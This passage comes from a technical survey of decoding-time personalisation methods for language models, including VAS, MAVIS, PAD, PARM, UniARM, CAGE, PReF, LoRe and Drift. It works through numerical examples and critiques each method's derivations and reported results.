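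Repeated training corrects the underrating of risky tokens but can overshoot. In the example with a safe and a risky token, the first round's guided model gets an average reward of 0.88 after the risky token. A second value network trained on that model's answers learns to predict 0.88, and with g = 2 the risky token then has a probability of 68%, above the optimal 61%. This happens because 0.88 leaves out the KL penalty for steering towards the good ending. Subtracting that penalty lowers the value to 0.72, which gives the optimal 61%.

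Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, include such a penalty as an option. They prove that, under idealised assumptions including perfectly accurate values, repeated rounds with the penalty never make the guided model worse. MAVIS is also designed for several rewards: it trains a small value network for each one over several rounds, then takes a weighted sum of their values using the user's weights. Carleton and colleagues report better trade-offs between rewards than they got by combining separately fine-tuned models.

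But as the separate values approach the exact ones, their sum develops the same error as prediction mixing. In the example with tokens A and B, decoding with plain VAS values starts with the better token 60% of the time, which is optimal, but with perfectly trained MAVIS values it would do so only 28% of the time. Repeating the training on the user's own weighted reward would avoid this, but would require a new value network for every set of weights.

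## Guiding each token with a reward model that takes the preference as input

PAD (personalised alignment at decoding-time) uses one reward model for all preferences, whereas VAS needs a value network for every reward dimension (Chen et al., 2024, revised 2025). PAD's reward model takes the user's preference in words, such as "helpful" or "humorous". It scores all the candidate tokens together, while each VAS network has to process them one by one. PAD uses the scores to alter the base model's choices without modifying the model itself. The theory comes from successor features, a technique for reusing what a reinforcement learning system has learned when its reward changes.

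### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered systems that stay in the same environment while the reward changes. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum,

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

For a language model, s is the prompt and the text so far, and a is the next token. The vector φ(s, a) lists features of that token in that place, and w holds the weight of each feature. Now fix a policy π, which here means a particular language model. The value of adding a to s and letting π write the rest is the average total of the rewards from that point on. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the average:

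Q(s, a) = E[w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + …] = w·E[φ₁ + φ₂ + …] = w·ψ(s, a)

The vector ψ(s, a) contains the successor features, which are the average future totals of each feature under π. (Barreto and colleagues also discount later rewards, which PAD does not. This ψ is unrelated to the one in Spectral Souping.)

Suppose the two features count jokes and technical terms. After one candidate token, the model goes on to write 2 jokes and 1 technical term on average, so ψ = (2, 1). After another candidate, ψ = (0.5, 3). A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) values these tokens at 1.9 and 0.75, while a user with weights (0.1, 0.9) values them at 1.1 and 2.75. The two users prefer different tokens, but both calculations use the same ψ for each token, so a new preference changes only the weights w.

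VAS relies on the same property when it adds separately trained value functions. It also has the same limit, because ψ describes what one fixed policy would write. According to *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), successor features give the value of an existing policy on a new task. The best policy for that task might write quite different text, and successor features don't give its value.

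Barreto and colleagues deal with this by keeping several old policies. For new weights w, their method, called generalised policy improvement, computes the value of each candidate action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy, though it may fall short of the optimum for the new weights.

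### Reading a reward from probabilities

PAD doesn't learn ψ by sampling answers and adding up features. Like DPO, it reads the reward from a trained model's probabilities. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal model recovers the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, the same step for a single token gives

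β · log[π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = V(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the exact value from the analysis of prediction mixing. The log-ratio therefore measures how much a token raises the value of the text. With β = 0.25, a token that raises the value from 0.40 to 0.55 becomes exp(0.6) = 1.8 times as probable.

*From r to Q* (2024) proves that, for a fixed reference model, reward functions and optimal value functions correspond one-to-one. So the log-ratios of a trained model correspond to some reward, but training has to ensure that it is the intended one.

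Chen and colleagues replace the single log-ratio with a vector of features,

φ(s, a) = log[π̂_θ(a | s) / π̂_ref(a | s)]

and score a token by w·φ(s, a). Here π̂_ref is a frozen copy of Llama-3-8B, and π̂_θ is the same model with a trained adapter. For an answer the user prefers, y⁺, and one the user rejects, y⁻, the training loss is

−log σ(β·w·[Σφ(y⁺) − Σφ(y⁻)])

where the sums run over the tokens of each answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training has two stages:

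1. Chen and colleagues hold w constant and train the adapter on pairs for all the preferences, so that it learns general features.
2. They freeze the adapter and train an added output layer that reads a preference and produces its w, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The training data had about 225,000 examples. About 160,000 covered helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and their combinations, 30,000 covered harmlessness alone, and 35,000 came from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training took three passes over the data on four H100 GPUs.

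The label "training-free" leaves out this training. *CARD* (2026), which uses PAD as a baseline, more accurately calls PAD "policy-training-free", since only the base model is untrained.

### One step of decoding

At each step, PAD takes the base model's 10 most probable next tokens and selects the one with the highest value of

log π₀(a | s) + g · w·φ(s, a)

where g is the guidance strength. Suppose only two candidates matter. Token A has a log-probability of −0.7 and features (0.9, −0.4), and token B has a log-probability of −0.9 and features (−0.2, 0.8). The table shows their scores at g = 1.

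| Weights w | Token A | Token B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.7 | −0.9 | A |
| (1, 0) | −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2 | −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1 | A |
| (0, 1) | −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1 | −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.7 + 0.25 = −0.45 | −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6 | A |

With equal weights, A wins because its higher base probability outweighs B's better preference score. If the two weights add up to 1, B wins once the weight on the preference score exceeds about 0.57. The choice switches abruptly at that point because PAD takes the highest-scoring token rather than sampling.

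*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the log-ratio without the base model's log-probability. It argues that even an exactly optimal model inherits the base model's biases and so can favour an answer with a lower reward. The method compares a DPO-trained model with the model it started from and selects the token with the highest ratio among those that are plausible under the trained model. This rule would select B in the last row of the table.

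A language model computes the probabilities of all next tokens together, so PAD can score 10 candidates with hardly more work than one.

Chen and colleagues don't report how well the reward model generates text by itself, and the formula shows why that baseline matters. If the base model and the reference model were identical and w·φ were an ordinary log-ratio, the two models' log-probabilities would cancel at g = 1, leaving only log π_θ, the reward model's own next-token log-probabilities. PAD would then write almost what the reward model would write by itself, but with more computation. In the main experiments, the base model was a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions, which is closely related to the reference model. Guidance has a clearer advantage when the base model is larger or of a different kind.

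### Where the derivation has gaps

The first difficulty is what the features are. A language model gives a token one log-probability, not 4,096 of them, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how their network turns one into the other. They assume that the personalised model satisfies

log π(a | s, p) = w·log π̂(a | s)

for a preference p. If each component of π̂ is a probability distribution, the right-hand side usually doesn't give another one. Suppose two components give a pair of tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and both weights are 0.5. The formula gives each token √0.16 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the components agreed, the total would be 1.

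So the formula needs a correction that depends on the text. Within one decoding step, the correction is the same for all candidate tokens, so it doesn't affect the choice. But the training loss compares sums over two different answers, and their corrections generally differ.

The argument has a larger gap where it moves from a fixed policy to the optimal one. For any fixed policy, Q = w·ψ, where w is the preference and ψ is the policy's successor features. Chen and colleagues then write Q* = w·ψ*, with a single ψ* for all preferences. But the optimal policy depends on w, so its successor features do too.

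In the example from prediction mixing, token A led to endings that scored (1, 0) or (0, 1) for conciseness and detail, token B led to (0.6, 0.6), and β was 0.25. The optimal value of A is 0.83 both for a user who cares only about conciseness and for one who cares only about detail. If the value were linear in w, A would also be worth 0.83 for a user who weights the two equally. Its true value for that user is 0.5, because both endings score 0.5, so B is the better token at 0.6.

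PAD can avoid this in practice because its output layer produces w from the words of the preference, rather than using a list of the user's weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The layer can give "helpful and humorous" a vector that is not the average of those for "helpful" and "humorous". The training data include such combinations, so the network may learn suitable vectors for them, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

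The text and the preference may also be less separate than the theory requires. The training prompts state the preference before the instruction, so the adapter may receive it as input too. The features φ could then change with the preference, and some of the personalisation might come from φ instead of w.

The paper also gives two different expressions for Q* − V*. The appendix uses β·log π*, while the definition of PAD uses the log-ratio of π* to the reference model. They differ in whether the value includes the reference model's log-probability. The decoding rule needs the log-ratio because the rule already adds the base model's log-probability, which would otherwise count twice when the base and reference models are the same.

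### What the bound for unseen preferences assumes

Chen and colleagues argue that PAD should do well on a new preference if it resembles one from training. For n old preferences with weights w₁, …, wₙ and a new one with weights w, their theorem limits the loss in value to

T · φ_max · min ‖w − wⱼ‖

where T is the maximum length of the answer, φ_max is the largest possible size of a feature vector, and the last factor is the distance from w to the nearest old weights.

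The idea is sound for a simpler method that reuses the optimal policy for the nearest old preference. Changing the weights changes each token's reward by at most φ_max times the size of the change. This can both lower the old policy's value and raise the best attainable value, so the loss is at most twice the expression above. With 128 tokens, features of size 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 25.6, which is loose given that the total reward can't exceed 128 for weights of size 1.

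As written, though, the theorem is about a different policy, which picks the token with the highest value to any old user under that user's own weights. Suppose two old users have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new user has weights (1, 0). The distance between the new user's weights and the first old user's is zero, so by the theorem there should be no loss. But if the final choice is between a token with features (0.8, 0) and one with features (0, 0.9), the policy picks the second, because its value to the second old user is 0.9. The new user gets 0 instead of 0.8. Barreto and colleagues avoid this error by evaluating every old policy with the new user's weights.

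PAD's decoding rule follows neither procedure, because it keeps no set of old policies and computes one score from one w. The theorem also assumes the value functions are exact, whereas Barreto and colleagues include a penalty for errors in them. Log-ratios have no natural upper limit, so φ_max may be very large.

Most importantly for personalisation, the theorem assumes the new weights are known, whereas PAD has to infer them from words it may never have seen in training. The inferred weights can be close to old ones and still be wrong. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends some guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, but those guarantees apply to generalised policy improvement, not to PAD's rule. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether PAD handles new preferences.

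### Results on helpful, harmless and humorous answers

The main tests used the 50 prompts from Personalized Soups and prompts from the HelpSteer2 validation set. Answers had at most 128 tokens. To compare each method with the unguided base model, GPT-4 scored both models' answers from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. They also scored the answers with reward models.

The table gives results on the Personalized Soups prompts. In the first row, PAD targeted one quality at a time and produced a separate set of answers for each. In the other rows, each method targeted all three qualities at once, and the merging and mixing methods used equal weights.

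| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD, one quality at a time | 74% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 1.28 |
| PAD, all three | 63% | 87% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 |
| Personalized Soups | 72% | 92% | 80% | 81% | −0.09 |
| Prediction mixing (MOD) | 60% | 84% | 78% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Rewarded Soups | 34% | 64% | 78% | 59% | 0.63 |

The fair comparison with merging and mixing uses PAD's 78% for all three qualities rather than its headline 84%. The 78% is higher than the rate for prediction mixing and lower than that for Personalized Soups. The reward models ranked Personalized Soups last, so they and GPT-4 clearly measured different things. Preference prompting, which uses no trained reward model, reached 78% for one quality at a time. With 50 prompts, a rate such as 74% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so many of these differences could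 be due to chance.

On HelpSteer2, PAD's win rate averaged 80% when it targeted a single quality and 69% when it targeted all three. With all three, its win rate for helpfulness was only 43%, so GPT-4 probably rated the base model's answers as more helpful.

Humour accounts for most of the gain in reward. When PAD steered toward one quality at a time, the humour score rose from −0.93 to 1.50, while helpfulness rose from 1.06 to 1.31 and harmlessness from 0.83 to 1.03. When it steered toward all three together, helpfulness fell slightly below the base model's score, to 0.96, and harmlessness hardly changed. The base model seldom jokes, so a little steering can raise its humour score a lot. Another table in the paper lists PAD's humour score as 0.82 instead of 1.50, with nearly the same scores for the other two qualities and no explanation for the difference.

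The reward scores may also favour PAD, because its reward model was probably trained on scores from some of the models later used to evaluate it. Chen and colleagues labelled most of the training data by following Rewards-in-Context, an earlier personalisation method, and took the reward models for the three qualities from the same work.

Chen and colleagues chose a guidance strength of g = 1 and 10 candidates because these settings gave the highest average reward on validation data. Raising g increased the rewards up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness declined. They suggest that strong guidance moves the text away from the base model's knowledge. Changing the number of candidates made little difference to the rewards.

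### New preferences and other base models

Chen and colleagues tested PAD on preferences outside the training set by combining three opposed pairs (expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual) into eight kinds of user. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's. For all eight kinds of user, PAD had a higher win rate than preference prompting and MetaAligner, which trains a second model to rewrite answers.

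But some of these preferences were probably not new to the reward model. Its HelpSteer2 training data included ratings for complexity and verbosity, which are close to the expert–preliminary and informative–concise pairs, and the paper's sample training prompt specifies an "expert and comprehensive" answer. The test shows that PAD can handle new wordings and combinations of qualities. It is weaker evidence that PAD can follow a preference unlike anything in training, such as one for answers written as dialogue.

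Chen and colleagues also used the same reward model to guide four other base models, with no further training.

| Base model | Average reward alone | Average reward with PAD | GPT-4 win rate of PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.61 | 0.96 | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 1.20 | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.97 | 0.96 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.21 | 1.45 | 85% |

Llama-2-7B-chat's helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose, but its average reward didn't improve because its humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08. A model that is already humorous seems to gain less from the guidance, although the humour score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 1.59 to 1.97.

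Of the four, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct divides text into the same tokens as the reward model. For the others, a candidate token may have no exact counterpart in the reward model's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they matched the tokens, which anyone guiding a model from another family would also have to do.

### Time and memory

On one H100 GPU, generation with PAD took two to three times as long as with the base model alone. A test that took the base model 120 seconds took 256 seconds when PAD chose the best candidate and 358 seconds when it sampled from the candidates. Memory use doubled from about 17 GB to 34 GB, and the increase is roughly what another 8-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits per parameter.

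PAD uses far less computation than VAS, which can need about 21 times as much as the base model. Adding reward dimensions doesn't change this, because PAD still runs a single reward model. However, PAD takes at least twice as long as a merged model to produce each answer.

### PARM and numerical preference weights

PAD takes a preference in words, which is convenient but imprecise. A user can ask for helpful and humorous answers, but can't directly ask for 70% helpfulness and 30% humor. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) conditions a token-level reward model on the numerical preference weights w.

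Lin and colleagues started from GenARM, an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each preference dimension. Each one is a language model trained on preference pairs, and the log-probability it gives a token serves as the token's reward. During generation, GenARM adds up these rewards using the user's weights, so every reward model has to run at every token. Lin and colleagues also object that separately trained models may conflict when combined.

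PARM trains one reward model whose parameters depend on w. It places a small matrix between the two factors of each adapter:

W(w) = W₀ + s·(B₁M₁A₁ + B₂M₂(w)A₂)

where s is a scaling constant. The first product is the same for everyone and learns features that all the preferences share. In the second, a linear layer computes M₂ from the user's weights. Both M₁ and M₂ have only 4 rows and 4 columns in the experiments, so a new user changes 16 numbers in each adapted matrix.

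Lin and colleagues prove that, with A and B fixed, an r × r middle matrix M can reach r² independent directions of change, while a diagonal one can reach only r. The extra directions make it easier to represent many preferences with the same A and B. They don't make the adapter more expressive for a single preference, since multiplying B by M gives an ordinary adapter of the same rank.

In each training step, they draw random preference weights, compute the reward model's loss on a batch of pairs for each dimension, and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. During generation, the next-token probabilities are

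π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · π_w(a | s)^g

where π_w is the reward model for weights w. Unlike PAD, this rule doesn't divide by a reference model, so the score reflects how likely a token is as well as how well it fits the preference. If π_w were still identical to the base model, guidance with g = 1 would square the base probabilities. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%, with no preference involved.

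Weighting the losses also differs from weighting the rewards. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4. One answer scores 0.1 higher on helpfulness, and the other scores 2 higher on harmlessness. The weighted reward is then 0.74 higher for the safer answer. But the pair's label records only which answer won on each dimension, so the loss for this pair is lowest when the model assigns a 60% probability to the more helpful answer being preferred. This is the same problem as pooling choices that don't record how much they matter, but within a single user. Averaging over many similar pairs may recover some of the missing information.

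### PARM's results and its successor UniARM

Lin and colleagues first tested the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, using Alpaca-7B as the base model and 11 sets of preference weights. They used two measures, and higher is better for both. Hypervolume is the area, measured from a fixed reference point, of score combinations that at least one of a method's settings matches or beats. The mean inner product is the average of w·r, the weighted reward that users with those weights would receive.

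*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with answers limited to 512 tokens instead of 1,024, and added a new method. The table shows both sets of results.

| Method | Hypervolume, PARM paper | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Mean inner product, PARM paper | Mean inner product, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 68.5 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Prediction mixing (MOD) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
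| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 | – | 3.58 |

The methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in both papers, which is good evidence that PARM offers better trade-offs than merging or mixing on this task. The size of its lead over GenARM is less certain. PARM's mean inner product was 224% higher than GenARM's in the first paper but 54% higher in the second, and the gap shrank mainly because GenARM's score more than doubled. These percentages also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards.

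In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with insurance fraud. The guided model lists ways to commit fraud when all the weight is on helpfulness, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advises the user to make accurate claims and keep documents. The weights control the answer, but a provider is unlikely to let users set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

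UniARM changes how the preference enters the reward model. Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's shared and preference-specific parts can learn overlapping features. In UniARM, all preferences use the same features h, and the user's weights determine how much to scale and shift each one:

h̃ = (1 + γ)·h + η

Each reward dimension has a text description, and the model computes γ and η from a weighted average of the descriptions' embeddings. It also trains on an overall label for each pair, derived from the weighted sum of the reward scores. Xie and colleagues present this as a way to reduce overfitting, but it also supplies the information about strength that PARM's labels lack. In the example above, the overall label would favour the safer answer.

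Most of the improvement came from the new architecture. UniARM's hypervolume was already 123.5 without the overall label, and adding the label raised it to 129.2. Scaling and shifting without the shared adapter reached only 99.5, lower than PARM's hypervolume.

PARM and UniARM can both guide models larger than their reward models. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding Alpaca-65B reached a hypervolume of 120.9 with PARM and 131.8 with UniARM. UniARM's lead was smaller than with the 7-billion-parameter base model. When Tulu-2-7B guided Tulu-2-13B on a task with three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), the hypervolumes were 119.2 for PARM and 125.6 for UniARM.

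Running one reward model instead of three saves time, but how much depends on the sizes of the models. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter base model, which does most of the computation in this setup, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. When the reward models had 7 billion parameters and the base model 13 billion, PARM took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens and GenARM took 18.6. UniARM was exactly as fast as PARM, and both had about 6.3 million trainable parameters, a third as many as GenARM.

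Reward models supplied all the scores in these comparisons, and Xie and colleagues used the same models to label UniARM's training pairs. The results show that the methods follow numerical weights, as measured by those reward models. Neither paper includes PAD in its tables, so it is unknown whether expressing a preference in numbers gives better answers than expressing it in words.

### Keeping the objectives separate

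Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object to combining several rewards into one weighted signal, because the sum can hide conflicts between them. Their method, CAGE, keeps a token-level reward model for each objective and treats the objectives as players in a game. Each player can add a bonus to any candidate token, up to its own weighted reward for that token. A player gains when the language model chooses tokens with a high reward for its objective, but its bonuses are subtracted from that gain. The language model shifts its probabilities towards tokens with a high total bonus, subject to a KL penalty. CAGE uses the probabilities at equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own bonuses.

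The CAGE paper reports better trade-offs than existing decoding methods. But according to one of its theorems, the equilibrium maximises the ordinary weighted sum of the rewards minus two penalties. One is the KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and the other discourages making any candidate much less probable than before. If the theorem holds, the separate rewards matter only through their weighted sum, so CAGE is a more cautious form of weighted guidance, and a user's weights still determine the compromise. It also takes more computation, because the algorithm repeatedly solves an optimisation problem for each objective at every decoding step.

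## Estimating a user's weights from a few choices

Merging, prediction mixing and guided decoding usually need a number for how much the user cares about each reward dimension. Few people could give such numbers, such as 0.7 for conciseness and 0.3 for detail, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. A system can therefore show the user pairs of answers, record the choices and work out which weights would explain them. This takes far less data than training a reward model for each person, because the system estimates only a few weights instead of millions of parameters.

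### What three choices reveal about two weights

The Bradley–Terry formula, which linked choices to a pooled reward in ordinary RLHF, also works for one person's weighted reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(w·[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / τ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the temperature τ describes how random the choices are. When τ is small, the user almost always picks the answer with the higher weighted reward, and as τ grows, the probability of picking either answer approaches 1/2.

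Take the three answers from Ana and Ben's example, which score (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1) for conciseness and detail. A new user, Carla, has an unknown weight c on conciseness and 1 − c on detail. She makes three choices:

- She prefers the short answer to the detailed one. The short answer's weighted reward is higher by 2c − 1.
- She prefers the medium answer to the short one. The medium answer's reward is higher by 0.6 − c.
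- She prefers the medium answer to the detailed one. The medium answer's reward is higher by c − 0.4.

If Carla always chose the answer with the higher reward, all three differences would be positive, so c would lie between 0.5 and 0.6. But people aren't always so consistent. The table assumes τ = 0.25 and compares five values of c that were equally likely before she chose. For each value, it gives the probability of each choice, the product of those probabilities, and that product's share of the sum of all five products.

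| c | Short over detailed | Medium over short | Medium over detailed | Product | Probability after three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.008 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.052 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.179 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.257 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.196 | 28% |

The last column is the posterior, the probability of each weight given the choices. Carla is very unlikely to have a strong preference for detail, but anything from an even balance to a strong preference for conciseness remains plausible. The average of the five weights, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 0.67. If she made thirty choices in the same proportions, the weight 0.7 would have a posterior probability of 91%.

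The result also depends on how consistently we assume the user chooses. With τ = 0.05, the same three choices give a probability of 76% for c = 0.5 and 23% for c = 0.7.

Some of Carla's choices carry no information about her weights. If one answer scores (0.7, 0.7) and the other (0.4, 0.4), the first one's weighted reward is 0.3 higher whatever c is.

### PReF: learning the dimensions from many users

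In Carla's case, someone had already picked conciseness and detail as the reward dimensions. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), learns the dimensions from data instead. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each filled cell records the user's choice. It then fits a short list of weights for each user and a short list of features for each pair, so that the weighted sums of the features predict the choices. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict which films someone will like. A neural network with half a billion parameters computes the features from the text, so PReF can also score new answers.

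Fitting the weights and features together is unstable, partly because many solutions give the same predictions. For example, doubling every weight and halving every feature leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of the table and penalises large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either step, the results varied more between training runs.

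The learned dimensions have no names. To label them, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers at both ends of the main directions of variation and asked how the two groups differed. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the traits that defined the simulated users in the training data.

For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits only the weights (eight in one experiment and six in another). This is an ordinary logistic regression, so it doesn't have the instability of the first stage. The resulting weighted reward can be used to guide a method such as VAS or to choose among sampled answers.

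PReF also picks its questions. It keeps a matrix H that adds up how much the previous choices revealed about each direction in the space of weights. If two answers differ by the feature vector d, the uncertainty about the user's choice between them is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d)

Suppose the choices so far give H a value of 2 for formality and 0.1 for length, with no cross term between them. A pair that differs by 1 in formality then scores √(1/2) ≈ 0.7, and a pair that differs by 1 in length scores √(1/0.1) ≈ 3.2. The next question should therefore compare a long answer with a short one. The system produces the pair by steering one answer along the most uncertain direction and the other in the opposite direction. In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

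### How PReF did with simulated and real users

Most of the experiments used simulated users. One dataset, Attributes, has 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for formal or humorous answers. GPT-4o made 100 choices for each user. The other dataset builds on PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from about 1,500 real people. PReF needs several users to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM has no such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate the participants from their written profiles and collected about 110,000 choices.

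AUC-ROC measured how well the learned rewards predicted new users' choices, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect ordering scores 100%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. PReF's generated answers also had higher win rates, by around 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes. A reward model trained on only one user's choices needed over 500 of them to perform well.

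Variational preference learning (VPL), an earlier method, encodes a user's choices as a vector and feeds it to a shared reward model. After five answers from a new user on Attributes, VPL scored 78% and PReF 77%. After 20, VPL had reached 80% and PReF 85%. (Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures as AUC-ROC in one place and as win rates over the unadapted model in another.)

On PRISM, answers written with a participant's own system prompt won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalised answers. PReF's answers won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. The same simulated user made the choices PReF learned from and judged the answers, so the comparison may favour PReF. Real participants might also judge the answers differently from the model simulating them.

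Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF in a small study with real people. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers, and PReF estimated their weights from the first 15. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it, chosen from a pool to suit the estimated weights. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Volunteers could also choose neither answer, which counted as a tie, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't say how they counted ties in the percentage. They report 28 volunteers in one passage of the paper and 25 in another, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT.

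Dimensions learned from simulated users carried over to real ones, which is encouraging. But some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. The study also had no control in which volunteers received revisions chosen for someone else's weights, so part of the 67% could come from revising the answer at all, or from traits that most people like.

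### LoRe and MTA

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar but simpler factorisation. It takes an existing reward model that represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, and trains one linear layer to turn these into a few basic rewards. Each user's weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Liking formality and liking informality would therefore need separate basic rewards, whereas PReF can represent both on a single dimension because it allows negative weights.

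LoRe doesn't need several people to judge the same pair, so Bose and colleagues could use PRISM's original human choices. They trained the basic rewards on half the users and estimated only the weights for the other half. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted these new users' remaining choices.

| Dataset | New users | Choices per new user | One pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
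| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users in PersonalLLM choose by a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. LoRe's accuracy on PersonalLLM shows that it can recover this structure when it exists, but does not show that real users' preferences have it.

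On Reddit summaries, LoRe's accuracy was only 2.4 points higher than the pooled model's in the table, which shows the version trained on 150 choices from each training user. With 100 choices per user, LoRe's accuracy was 66.2% and the pooled model's was 60.0%, so the advantage shrank as the pooled model received more data. The annotators were judging the quality of summaries, and people may differ less on that than on style.

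The PRISM result is the most impressive because it used only four choices. VPL scored 58.2% on the same new users, lower than the pooled model. LoRe's advantage probably comes from letting the reward function differ between people. For any one user, that function is linear in the same 4,096 numbers as the pooled model's, so it is no more expressive, and accuracy rose as new users supplied more choices. One could test this explanation by giving every new user the same average weights and measuring how much of the 10-point gain remains.

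Bose and colleagues tested only whether LoRe predicts choices between existing answers. Generating a better answer also requires a method such as merging or guided decoding, which introduces its own errors.

*MTA* (2025), short for merge-then-adapt, shares whole adapters between users instead of reward dimensions. It trains adapters for a limited group of users, finds the two most similar to the new user and merges their adapters. It can then train a much smaller adapter on top with the new user's examples. This avoids defining reward dimensions, but the merge depends on having similar users in the group. Someone who wants formal answers with jokes may have no close match, even if the group includes people who want one or the other. Two people can also have similar records because they ask about the same subjects, yet want different answers.

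### Drift: attributes defined by prompts

PReF, LoRe and MTA all need data from other users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid this by describing a preference as a weighted sum of attributes such as "emotional", "concise" or "technical", and scoring each attribute with a small language model that needs no further training. The model computes the probability of an answer twice, once with a plain prompt ("You are an AI assistant") and once with the attribute added ("You are an emotional AI assistant"). The attribute's score is

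log π(y | attribute prompt) − log π(y | plain prompt)

An answer that becomes more probable when the prompt asks for emotion gets a positive score for "emotional".

Drift estimates a user's weights by subtracting the rejected answer's scores from the chosen answer's in every pair, adding up the differences and scaling the result to length 1. Suppose the differences for "concise" and "emotional" in three choices are (3, −5), (1, 1) and (2, −4). Their sum is (6, −8), which has length 10, so the weights are (0.6, −0.8). The negative weight means the user tends to reject emotional answers. The calculation takes almost no time once the model has scored the answers, so Kim and colleagues could start with 41 attributes and keep the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative.

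During generation, the weights change the main model's logits:

new logits = main logits + g · Σ wᵢ · (small model's logits with attribute i − its logits with the plain prompt)

where g is the guidance strength. With seven attributes, the small model processes eight prompts for every token. Drift is training-free in a stronger sense than PAD, because it doesn't train a reward model either.

The weights only roughly approximate a Bradley–Terry fit. Kim and colleagues argue that maximising σ(z) is the same as maximising z, which is true for one pair but not for several. A pair has less influence on a Bradley–Terry fit once the weights explain it well, whereas Drift's sum counts large differences in full. Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, a few long answers could dominate the result. Overlapping attributes, such as "concise" and "blunt", can each get full credit for the same choices.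 Scaling the weights to length 1 also makes them just as large after one choice as after fifty, even though one choice justifies much less confidence.

Kim and colleagues report that Drift predicted a user's choices with 70% accuracy after 50 examples, better than a conventional reward model trained on 500. They attribute this result to one PRISM participant, but elsewhere they describe training on 10 to 40 examples for PRISM users and up to 500 for simulated ones, so it is unclear whether the comparison involved a PRISM participant or a simulated user. They selected only six PRISM participants because few had made more than 50 choices.

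### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

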